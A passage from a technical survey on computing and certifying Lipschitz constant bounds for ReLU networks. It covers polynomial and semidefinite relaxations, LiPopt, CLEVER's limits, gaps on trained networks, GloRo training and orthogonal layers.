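
Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, let each slope take any value from 0 to 1. The maximum of p is then 6, compared with 8 for the product of layer norms and 4 for the true constant.

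Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, close the gap between 6 and 4. For a ReLU with input z and slope s, they require

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0

The equation makes the slope s either 0 or 1, and the inequality forces it to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. With these constraints, the first two units in the example can no longer be active together, so the maximum falls to 4. In deeper networks, z depends on the outputs of earlier units. The conditions y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 describe such an output y exactly.

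The encoding allows both slopes at z = 0. As with LipMIP, the result is always a valid upper bound, and it is exact for networks in general position, as Jordan and Dimakis define that term.

### Moment relaxations

Maximizing a polynomial is NP-hard in general. A moment relaxation makes the problem convex by replacing every monomial with a new variable. With one slope s and one direction t, there are separate variables for s, t, s², st and t². The objective and constraints become linear, but nothing yet connects the variable for st with those for s and t. The moment matrix restores part of the connection:

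[ 1, s, t ; s, s², st ; t, st, t² ]

For actual numbers s and t, this matrix has no negative eigenvalue, because multiplying it on both sides by a vector (a, b, c) gives (a + bs + ct)². The relaxation requires that the matrix of new variables also have no negative eigenvalue. For example, the vector (0, 1, −1) then gives s² − 2st + t² ≥ 0, so the variable for st is at most the average of the variables for s² and t², neither of which can exceed 1.

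The new variables can be values at a single point or averages over several points, called moments. The relaxation therefore enforces a constraint such as (s₁ − ½)(2x1 − 1) ≥ 0 only on average. In the example, with both inputs between −1 and 1, this lets s₁ and s₂ both average 0.947, and the bound is 5.79.

This is the relaxation of order 1. The relaxation of order 2 has a variable for each monomial up to degree 4, and its moment matrix has a row for each monomial up to degree 2. Each constraint must also hold on average when multiplied by the square of any linear expression. In the example, this lowers the bound to 4, the true constant.

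Higher orders continue the pattern and never make the bound worse. Chen and colleagues state that the bounds approach the exact maximum as the order rises if the constraints include an explicit limit on the length of the vector of all variables, which ensures the Archimedean condition. The network's inputs must therefore lie in a bounded domain, such as the cube of all images. For almost all problems, some finite order gives the exact value, but one does not know in advance which.

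The moment matrix of order d in n variables has (n + d)! / (n! d!) rows. The example has seven variables (two inputs, two directions and three slopes), so the matrix has 8 rows at order 1, 36 at order 2 and 120 at order 3. An MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units has 2,068 variables. Its matrix has 2,069 rows at order 1, which is near the limit for standard solvers, and about 2.1 million at order 2.

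### The same bound as a sum of squares

Each moment relaxation has a dual problem, which is to find a proof that p never exceeds a bound λ where the constraints hold. The proof consists of writing λ − p as a sum of squares plus constraints multiplied by sums of squares. All of these terms are nonnegative where the constraints hold, so λ − p is too. The relaxation's order limits the degree of the terms.

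For the example, the main step is an identity that holds whenever s₁ and s₂ are 0 or 1:

1 − s₁ − s₂ = (s₁ + s₂ − 1)² · [(s₁ − ½)(2x1 − 1) + (s₂ − ½)(−2x1 − 1)]

Each side equals −1 when both slopes are 1, 0 when only one slope is 1, and 1 when both slopes are 0. The brackets contain the two linking constraints, so the right side cannot be negative, which means s₁ + s₂ is at most 1. Since t₁, t₂ and s₃ are also at most 1, p is at most 4. The proof places no limit on x₁ or x₂, so the bound holds for all inputs.

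The identity multiplies degree-2 constraints by a degree-2 square, which the order-2 relaxation allows. The order-1 relaxation allows only constant multipliers for these constraints, so it rules out this proof.

### Shor's relaxation and LipSDP

When the objective and constraints are all quadratic, the order-1 relaxation is Shor's relaxation, a standard method from the 1980s. Latorre and colleagues show that an earlier semidefinite bound by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, for networks with one hidden layer, is Shor's relaxation of the problem with free slopes. They also note that this bound is within a constant factor of the free-slope maximum, although that maximum can be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

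LipSDP belongs at the same level. It is the dual of Shor's relaxation for a different quadratic problem, one that maximizes the squared change in the output subject to v(u − v) ≥ 0 for every unit.

With two hidden layers, p contains products of three variables, so Shor's relaxation no longer applies directly. Adding a variable for every product of a slope in one layer and a slope in the other makes p quadratic again. For two layers of 100 units, this adds 10,000 variables, which Chen and colleagues consider too many for any semidefinite solver.

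### LiPopt and linear programs

LiPopt, by Latorre and colleagues, uses linear programs, which solvers can handle at much larger sizes. It rescales every variable s to lie between 0 and 1, so any product of factors of the form s or 1 − s is non-negative. If λ − p is a sum of such products with non-negative weights, then λ is an upper bound on p. Finding the smallest such λ for products up to a chosen degree is a linear program, because only λ and the weights are unknown.

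In the example, let τ₁ = (t₁ + 1)/2. Then

1 − t₁s₁ = (1 − s₁) + 2s₁(1 − τ₁)

Treating the other two terms of p the same way and doubling everything proves the bound of 6 at degree 2. A higher degree cannot improve this bound, because 6 is the exact maximum for free slopes.

In general, LiPopt's bounds approach the free-slope maximum as the degree rises, and reach it by the time the degree equals the number of variables, n. Because p is linear in each variable separately, λ − p is then a weighted sum of 2ⁿ products, one for each corner of the cube, and each weight is the value of λ − p at that corner. Even at degree 2, an MNIST network with 100 hidden units has about 1.6 million products, and at degree 3 it has over 900 million. The degree must be at least the number of weight matrices, because that is the degree of p.

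LiPopt reduces these numbers by using missing connections. It groups each unit in the last hidden layer with everything that feeds into it, and uses only products within a group. In the example, the third unit does not receive x1, so no product has to combine s₃ with t₁. The saving is small for fully connected networks but large for convolutional ones, where each group covers a small part of the image. In a pruned network, the groups may not overlap as the convergence theorem requires. The bounds are still valid but may not reach the free-slope maximum.

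Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, after pruning 95% of its weights without loss of accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, the product of layer norms gave a bound of 691.5, and Shor's relaxation gave 98.8. LiPopt gave 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4. The steepest gradient in a random sample was 84.2, so the degree-4 bound is at most 5% too high, though this tightness depends on the pruning.

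### Mixing relaxation orders

Applying order 2 to all variables takes too much computation, and the usual ways of exploiting sparsity don't help because each hidden unit depends on every pixel. Chen and colleagues therefore apply order 2 only to pairs of variables, such as a unit's slope and its input, and order 1 to all variables together. Each pair needs a matrix with only six rows. They use only order 1 for the equation that defines a unit's input in terms of the pixels. They call the method heuristic, but its bounds are certified because it only drops constraints from the full order-2 relaxation.

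The table gives the bounds for the example network with both inputs between −1 and 1.

| Method | Bound in the maximum norm |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 8 |
| Free slopes, with LiPopt or Shor's relaxation | 6 |
| Exact ReLU encoding, order 1 | 5.79 |
| Exact ReLU encoding, mixed orders | 5.20 |
| Exact ReLU encoding, order 2 for all variables | 4 |
| True constant | 4 |

A semidefinite program isn't always tighter than a linear one. The linear relaxation of LipMIP gives 4.67 on the same domain because it uses limits on each unit's input. Widening the input range to −10 to 10 raises the order-1 bound to 5.998 and the mixed bound to 5.99, so the exact encoding is then barely tighter than free slopes.

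In their tests, Chen and colleagues used that range of inputs to represent a global bound. Each result in the table is for one random network, with the solver time in brackets. The lower bound is the steepest gradient found at 50,000 random inputs. For the network with two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues used order 1 with extra matrices for the products of three variables.

| Network | Lower bound | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 | Chen and colleagues |
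|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 hidden units, few connections | 1.05 | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.45 (3 s) |
| Same sizes, most connections | 1.86 | 4.68 (71 s) | Out of memory | 2.68 (10 s) |
| 40 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 10, medium number of connections | 0.48 | 1.68 (5 s) | 0.85 (7.8 h) | 1.16 (166 s) |
| Same sizes, most connections | 0.62 | 3.57 (6 s) | Out of memory | 2.05 (174 s) |

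LiPopt is competitive on sparsely connected networks. On the denser networks, the semidefinite bounds are much tighter, and they also take less time to compute when the network has one hidden layer.

The largest test was an MNIST classifier with 500 hidden units. For one class score, the mixed method gave a bound of 14.56 after 3.4 hours on a laptop. Shor's relaxation of the exact encoding gave 17.85 after 48 minutes, and LiPopt ran out of memory. The largest gradient norm found by sampling was 9.69, so the mixed bound is at most about 50% too high. The bound holds for inputs between −10 and 10, a range that contains every image, so it is a global guarantee for image inputs.

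Chen and colleagues also bounded the Lipschitz constant of the difference between every pair of class scores, solving 45 separate problems on a domain that contains all images and their perturbed versions. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. Certifying an image then only requires comparing its margins with the bounds multiplied by the perturbation radius. Of the 10,000 test images, 98.8% passed at a maximum-norm radius of 0.01, 90.2% at 0.05 and 67.6% at 0.1. The original certificate for this network had reached 65% at 0.1, so the improvement is small. The network was also an easy case, since Raghunathan and colleagues had trained it with a penalty based on their own semidefinite bound.

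### Copositive multipliers

Another way to tighten a relaxation is to use the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. If a ReLU has input q and output y, then y and y − q are both non-negative and their product is zero. The product of any two such quantities, even from different units, is also non-negative, so an inequality such as y₁y₂ ≥ 0 is valid although y₁y₂ is not a square.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara and colleagues use this in a semidefinite program for networks with one hidden layer, with copositive matrices as multipliers. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v with nonnegative entries. A matrix without negative eigenvalues must satisfy this for all vectors, which is a stricter condition, so copositive matrices give more valid inequalities. Ebihara and colleagues prove that these inequalities include those from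 several earlier methods.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so the program uses only matrices without negative entries, which are always copositive. Going beyond this restriction quickly increases the computation required. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes all valid quadratic constraints on a layer of n ReLUs, but its semidefinite program has 2ⁿ matrix conditions even after relaxing copositivity.

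### Proving that a bound is exact

A relaxation's solution can sometimes prove that the relaxation's bound is exact. The dual of the program by Ebihara and colleagues contains a moment matrix for the network's inputs and the outputs of its hidden units. If the optimal matrix has rank 1, it is the product of a vector with its own transpose. That vector contains a worst-case input, at which the output changes by exactly the certified amount, so the bound is exact.

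They applied the test to the same 500-unit MNIST classifier, for a ball of Euclidean radius 0.1 around an image of a 2. Only 26 units could change between active and inactive within the ball, so they replaced the other 474 with linear terms, which leaves the network's outputs there unchanged. The smaller program took 38 minutes. It proved that the score vector moves by at most 0.1416 from its value at the centre, and the matrix had rank 1. Changing the class would take a movement of at least 0.1485, so the classifier is robust in the ball. (The paper calls 0.1416 the local Lipschitz constant, but it is a total change. Dividing by the radius gives a rate of 1.416, which covers only pairs that include the centre.)

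If the rank is higher, the test is inconclusive, because an exact bound can have several worst-case inputs and the solver may return a mixture of them. Multiple worst-case inputs are likely when maximizing a gradient, because the gradient is constant throughout a linear region. Higher-order relaxations have a more general test called flat truncation, which compares the rank of the moment matrix with that of a smaller matrix for monomials of lower degree. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* uses this test to confirm that a relaxation is tight.

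### Attempts to reach larger networks

The 500-unit classifier from 2020 appears to be the largest network with a global Lipschitz bound from a moment relaxation. Newer work has made related relaxations faster, but mostly for other problems.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) bounds a network's output over a set of inputs. It requires the moment matrix to have no negative entries as well as no negative eigenvalues, which is the dual of the copositive approach. To save memory, it writes the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, the method gave the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation often left large gaps.

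The new problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum, which is not a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues can certify that a solution is globally optimal, but their current procedure solves another semidefinite program as large as the original. Until they speed up this step, the method does not give certified bounds at larger sizes.

Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda (2026), in *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization*, use the fact that a network computes its output step by step. Their relaxations add variables for the intermediate results, so each moment matrix covers only one step or two neighbouring ones. They obtained certified bounds for polynomial problems with up to a thousand variables and also applied the method to neural networks. Matrix size depends on how many numbers pass from one step to the next, so the method suits deep, narrow networks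 better than wide ones.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds semidefinite bounds to bound propagation, a fast method that passes linear bounds on each unit's value through the network. For a layer of n ReLUs and a Euclidean ball centred at zero, the new bounds can be up to √n times tighter. The method verifies local robustness around given inputs and does not compute a global Lipschitz bound.

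## How far are certified bounds from what networks actually do?

In trained networks, the product of layer norms can exceed the steepest slope found at any input by a factor of three or by 40 orders of magnitude, depending on the architecture. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two. Locating it requires good lower bounds and, for small networks, exact computation.

### Searching for steep inputs

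The simplest lower bound is the largest gradient norm at a set of inputs, or the largest Jacobian norm if the network has several outputs. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute it over the training set. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and each one needs a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. They estimate that one pass over the training images takes almost as much computation as training the network.

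They therefore used samples for most ImageNet measurements. For ResNet18, they also measured the full training set, where the steepest slope was about 279. The steepest slope among 50,000 random images was on average 21% lower, and among 400,000 images 6% lower. Since the maximum was still rising at that size, there are probably steeper inputs outside the training set.

Another method is to divide the change in output between two inputs by the distance between them. This ratio is the average slope along the line between the inputs, so flat stretches lower it. In the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), the slope is 2.83 at both (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The outputs there are 1 and 3 and the points are 2 apart, so the ratio is only 1. On a small trained network, Khromov and Singh found a largest gradient norm of 19.4, while the largest ratio between two training points was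 8.8.

Adversarial inputs help surprisingly little in finding steeper slopes. Khromov and Singh attacked every training image of six convolutional networks, allowing a Euclidean change of up to 0.5, and measured the slope at the altered images. The steepest slope was between 6% lower and 4% higher than at the original images. The attack searches for inputs with a high loss, and the network is not necessarily steep there.

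Gradient ascent on the slope works for smooth activations but not directly for ReLU. A ReLU network has a constant gradient within each linear region, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow there. One can instead move two inputs apart or together to increase the ratio of output distance to input distance, or search on a smoothed copy of the network and then measure the original's slope at the inputs found.

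The result of any such search depends on which inputs it samples. In the example network, the third unit is inactive whenever x2 is negative, so sampling only those inputs never finds a slope above 2, even though the true constant is 2.83.

### Why CLEVER is not a certificate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which tries to estimate the steepest slope that sampling has missed:

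1. Draw many batches of random inputs from a ball around the input of interest.
2. In each batch, record the largest gradient norm of the difference between two class scores.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distributions for the maximum of many random values, and this family has a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the score difference by it to get a robustness radius.

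The result can be above or below the true Lipschitz constant, so it is not a bound in either direction. The fitted upper end lies beyond every slope in the sample and may exceed any slope the network has. The result can also be too low if the samples miss a steep region. If all samples in the example network have negative x2, large batches all have a maximum of 2, and the fit cannot detect the slope of 2.83 elsewhere. The theory also fits ReLU networks only loosely, because they have finitely many gradients. With large enough batches, the maxima all take the same value instead of following a Weibull distribution.

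Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructs a case where CLEVER fails. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant, although the network is about as easy to attack as before. A staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so he replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. Suppose there is one input and the ramps cover a millionth of its range. The slope on a ramp is then a million times that of the original network, but 512,000 random samples have about a 60% chance of missing every ramp.

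*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It adds that widely spread samples are likely to escape a small flat area around the input, and it treats non-differentiable layers as the remaining concern. These points make failure less likely in ordinary networks, but they do not rule out the ramps, which are differentiable almost everywhere.

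### What the gap measures

The gap is the certified upper bound divided by the attainable lower bound. It equals the factor by which the upper bound is too high times the factor by which the lower bound is too low, so a large gap alone does not show which bound is responsible.

In the example network, the product of layer norms gives an upper bound of 6.93 and sampling at negative x2 gives a lower bound of 2, so the gap is a factor of 3.46. The true constant is 2.83, so the upper bound is 2.45 times too high and the lower bound is 1.41 times too low. If we change the first two biases from −1 to 1 and sample only where x2 is negative and x1 is outside the strip from −1/2 to 1/2, the bounds stay the same but the true constant rises to 4.47. The lower bound then has the larger error, a factor of 2.24 compared with 1.55 for the upper bound.

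For the original network, we can trace each step of the gap to a cause:

| Value for the example network | Euclidean constant | Increase over the row above | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope sampled at negative x2 | 2 | – | – |
| True constant | 2.83 | 41% | The samples miss the regions where the third unit is active |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.47 | 58% | The bound ignores the biases, which keep the first two units from being active together |
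| Writing ReLU as half the identity | 5.70 | 27% | Half of the bound ignores how well the layers' directions match |
| Product of layer norms | 6.93 | 22% | The whole bound ignores how well the directions match |

Rescaling the third unit's weights would remove the last two increases, but not the one from 2.83 to 4.47.

### Comparison with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used their exact method, LipMIP, to measure the errors of other methods. They trained 20 networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, each with three hidden layers of 20 units, and tested each on 20 balls of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm. They also trained 20 networks with ten inputs on synthetic data and tested them on the whole unit cube. The table gives each method's average error relative to the exact Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm.

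| Method | Handwritten digits, small balls | Synthetic data, whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 random inputs | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimate is too high in one column and too low in the other, which confirms that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A Lipschitz constant that is 37% too low gives a radius 59% too large.

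On the digits, the product bound is on average about 3.1 times too high, and the random search is about 1.7 times too low. On the synthetic data, the factors are 11 and 1.5. Most of the gap therefore comes from the upper bound, although the random search also misses a substantial part of the true slope.

FastLip and the linear relaxation use limits on each unit's input. They give the closest bounds on the small balls, probably because many units can't switch on or off there. On the whole cube, where more units can switch, LipSDP's bound is much closer than theirs.

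The comparison is unfair to LipSDP, SeqLip and the product in two ways. They bound the Euclidean constant, whereas the exact value is for the maximum norm, and converting their bounds to that norm multiplies them by 28 for the digits. They also cover all inputs, whereas the exact value for the digits covers only a small ball. Jordan and Dimakis apply the same factor of 28 when they measure input changes by the sum of absolute values, which makes LipSDP's bound for the digits 162 times too high. That case needs no conversion, because no single partial derivative can exceed the gradient's Euclidean length. Without the factor, LipSDP's bound is 5.8 times too high.

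However, the table may understate LipSDP's bound, because Jordan and Dimakis used the disproved version, LipSDP-Network. The valid version, LipSDP-Neuron, can only give the same value or a higher one.

### What theory says about random networks

Theorems about networks with random weights show how the true Lipschitz constant changes with width and depth. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) study ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units and one output. The weights are drawn from normal distributions with variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer, so each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. For one hidden layer, they prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant very likely lies between two fixed multiples of √d, almost regardless of the width.

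The product of layer norms does depend on the width. By standard results on random matrices, the first layer's norm is close to √2 when N is much larger than d, every later hidden layer's norm is close to 2√2, and the output weights have a length of about √N. The product is therefore roughly

√2 · (2√2)^(L−1) · √N

With 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units, the product is about 150, while the true constant is on the order of 10. Using a hundred times as many units makes the product about ten times larger but leaves the true constant at the same order. This is because, within any one region, changes in the 100 inputs can move the hidden layer in only about 100 of its 10,000 dimensions. Most of the output weights' length lies in the other dimensions and has no effect.

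For deep networks, the upper bound of Geuchen and colleagues still contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that the true constant does not grow that way. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, it is very likely to be within fixed factors of

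√(d · ln(eL))

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8 and the product of layer norms by about 11,600. Biases can make a network steeper, but for common bias distributions the proved upper bound grows only as the square root of the depth.

In these networks, the gradient norm at a single fixed input is within a factor of about √ln(eL) of the true Lipschitz constant, so almost all of the gap comes from looseness in the upper bound.

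The theorem for deep networks requires a width of at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL), where d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion units per layer even if the constant is 1. The theorem also describes networks before training, and training changes their slopes a great deal.

### Measurements on trained networks

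Khromov and Singh computed both bounds for networks trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constants. The smallest network had two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. The lower bound, its steepest slope at the 45 training points, was 135.8. The upper bound, the product of its layer norms, was 389.1. A search over a million points in the input plane found a slope of 144.2. If that is the steepest slope anywhere, the lower bound was 6% too low and the upper bound was 2.7 times too high. The training points gave a good estimate because the steepest region was near a decision boundary, and the boundaries ran close to the training points.

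For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope found at any of 200,000 ImageNet images, which is too large to certify any usable radius. The product was already about 10²⁷ before training. The calculation treats every max-pooling layer as having a Lipschitz constant of 1, but ResNet50's pooling windows overlap, so the correct product is even higher.

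Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer to the "effective" constant, meaning the steepest slope at or near realistic inputs. To test this, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images at which ResNet18 was steepest. The slopes at these averaged images were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. Adding random noise to the inputs of smaller networks also changed the maximum slope very little.

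This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but a global certificate must cover the whole input space, and none of these tests included a search for inputs far from the data where the network's output changes steeply. ResNet50 is too large for exact methods, so its true Lipschitz constant could lie anywhere between the two bounds. Khromov and Singh give only lower bounds for vision transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded.

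The next table shows how the two bounds change with training, depth and the amount of data. Apart from the ResNet50 row, the results are for fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a dataset of digit-like signals with 40 values each. The last four rows follow from power laws that Khromov and Singh fitted to their measurements.

| Change | Steepest slope at data points | Product of layer norms | Gap |
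|---|---|---|---|
| Training, one hidden layer of 256 units | × 63 | × 66 | × 1.05 |
| Training, one hidden layer of 65,536 units | × 40 | × 10 | × 0.25 |
| ResNet50, from epoch 60 to epoch 90 | × 1.2 | × 19 | × 16 |
| From two to five hidden layers, before training | × 0.1 | × 1.3 | × 13 |
| From two to five hidden layers, after training | × 6.4 | × 21 | × 3.3 |
| From 100 to 4,000 training examples | × 3.9 | × 7.1 | × 1.8 |

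Khromov and Singh write that the two bounds rapidly diverge during training. In the networks with one hidden layer, the difference between the bounds grew rapidly, but their ratio hardly changed with 256 units and fell by three-quarters with 65,536. In ResNet50, the ratio grew.

Before training, the gap grew about 13-fold as depth increased from two to five hidden layers. The formulas for very wide random networks give a factor of about 18, which is close given that these layers had only 64 units.

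The exact Lipschitz constants that Jordan and Dimakis computed also rise during training, so the increase is not just a property of the bounds. In their tests on small networks, the exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the errors of the fast methods kept growing.

Over a larger range of widths, the steepest slope first rises and then falls. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 5, 7, 10, 20, 30 and 40 channels in the first layer, Khromov and Singh found maximum slopes of 148, 634, 756, 172, 124 and 106. The slope peaks where the number of weights is close to the number of training images, which is also where the error on new images tends to peak. Even wider networks can fit the training data with a smoother function. The product of layer norms often follows the same pattern, but for fully connected networks on MNIST1D it starts to rise again at very large widths.

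A network with a larger Lipschitz constant can be just as robust if its margins are also larger. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so margins and slopes can grow together during training. A comparison of two networks' robustness therefore has to divide each network's margins by its Lipschitz bound.

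## Can networks be trained so that a cheap global bound is enough?

Ordinary training doesn't constrain the product of layer norms, which is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Training can keep the bound small by including it in the objective, or by using layers whose Lipschitz constants are always at most 1. For networks trained in these ways, the bound now certifies about four in five CIFAR-10 test images at a small radius. On ImageNet it still certifies fewer than half, and the networks' accuracy on unperturbed images is well below that of ordinary networks.

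### GloRo: training against abstention

The GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues compute the usual class scores plus one for the abstention output ⊥. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. The extra score is

s_⊥ = the largest value of sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j

Within distance ε, score j can fall by at most Kⱼε and score i can rise by at most Kᵢε. If sⱼ is above s_⊥, no other class can overtake j, so the prediction is locally robust with radius ε. Otherwise the network abstains. A tighter version replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change.

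Using ε/2 in this formula is enough for global robustness with radius ε, because two answered inputs at most ε apart must then have the same class as their midpoint.

Because ⊥ is never the correct label, the usual cross-entropy loss penalizes every abstention on a training image. Training can reduce this penalty by widening the margin or shrinking the layer norms. At the input (1, 1), the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2) gives class A a lead of 3 over class B. With ε = 0.5 and the product bound of 6.93, ⊥ leads B by 3.46, which is more than A does, so the network abstains. Rescaling the third unit lowers the product to 4.47 without changing the function. This reduces ⊥'s lead over B to 2.24, which is less than A's, so the network outputs A.

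Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with two earlier methods for training certifiable networks and with randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by taking a vote among the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

| Dataset and Euclidean radius | GloRo, plain accuracy | GloRo, verified robust accuracy | Better of the two earlier methods | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
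| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 16.9% |

GloRo's advantage over earlier work is smaller than the table suggests. An appendix lists BCOP, a 2019 method with orthogonal convolutions, at 56.7% on MNIST with the larger radius and 58.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly above GloRo. It also lists the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which uses the same kind of global bound, at 38.1% on CIFAR-10. The architectures differ, but the comparison suggests that results depend heavily on how training uses the bound.

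Training also made the bound much tighter. On MNIST, a search found a slope of 1.9, and the certified bound was 2.3. The corresponding figures were 11.0 and 15.8 on CIFAR-10, and 5.9 and 12.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. No valid global bound for the CIFAR-10 network can be below 11.0, so a tighter one could raise its verified robust accuracy from 58% to at most 64%.

### Can a global constant do as well as local ones?

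For a fixed function, a local Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the global one, so local bounds can certify more points. But Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify every point in a finite set at radius ε, another function makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with its global constant.

The proof constructs this function for two classes:

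1. Divide the space into Voronoi cells, one per point, each containing the inputs closer to that point than to any other. Let B be the set of walls between cells whose points have different classes.
2. Define g(x) as the distance from x to B divided by ε, with a positive sign in cells of one class and a negative sign in cells of the other.
3. The global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. For two inputs on the same side, the distance to B cannot change by more than the distance between them. For inputs on opposite sides, the line between them crosses B, so their distances to B add up to at most its length.
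4. By the same midpoint argument, two certified points of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Every place on B is equally far from two such points, and no other point is closer, so every point in the set is more than ε from B. Its value of g therefore exceeds 1 in size, which is enough to certify radius ε.

In an example with five training points, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, only the last two have label 1, so B is the single point 0.55. For ε = 0.14, g(x) = (x − 0.55)/0.14 certifies all five points. The linear rule that Izza and Marques-Silva fitted to the same points has a radius of only 0.0054 at 0.7.

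The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function. On new inputs, g is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which usually performs poorly on photographs. Even if training finds a good function with a small Lipschitz constant, the product of layer norms may be too loose a bound to certify it.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised this last objection in 2018. They also penalized the weight norms of a two-layer network and got poor results on MNIST. Leino and colleagues concede that their theorem does not resolve the objection, but they point to their experiments, in which the product was tight enough to compete with methods that need more computation. This is good evidence for the networks they trained, although on Tiny-ImageNet the bound was still about twice the steepest slope found.

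### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A more direct approach is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product cannot exceed 1. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix with WᵀW = I, which preserves length because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². MaxMin sorts values in pairs, so it only rearranges them. If a network uses only orthogonal matrices and MaxMin, its Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists, and the bound of 1 is exact. This removes both causes of looseness in the product bound, mismatched directions and inactive units.

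Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal by itself. Adding a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I only keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, which does not guarantee the bound of 1. Björck's method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which moves each singular value towards 1. For example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four rounds.

Other methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A). This is also the inverse of exp(A), so exp(A) is orthogonal. The Cayley transform, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, replaces the exponential with a matrix inversion. Luo and colleagues note that this transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. For convolutions, one can apply such a conversion to the small matrix at each spatial frequency.

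*LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, avoids the conversion by making each training step a small rotation of an orthogonal matrix. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix multiplications and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with shifts. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel and mixes the channels again.

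### Why ReLU loses expressive power

A ReLU network whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 cannot compute the absolute value |x|, even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and no layer can enlarge a change in the input, so no layer may shrink one either. A ReLU layer shrinks a change whenever an inactive unit blocks part of it, so every unit whose input varies would always have to be active. The network would then be linear and could not compute |x|.

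MaxMin avoids this problem and can represent |x| with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts the result into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second, (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|. In GloRo networks, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised verified robust accuracy by several percentage points.

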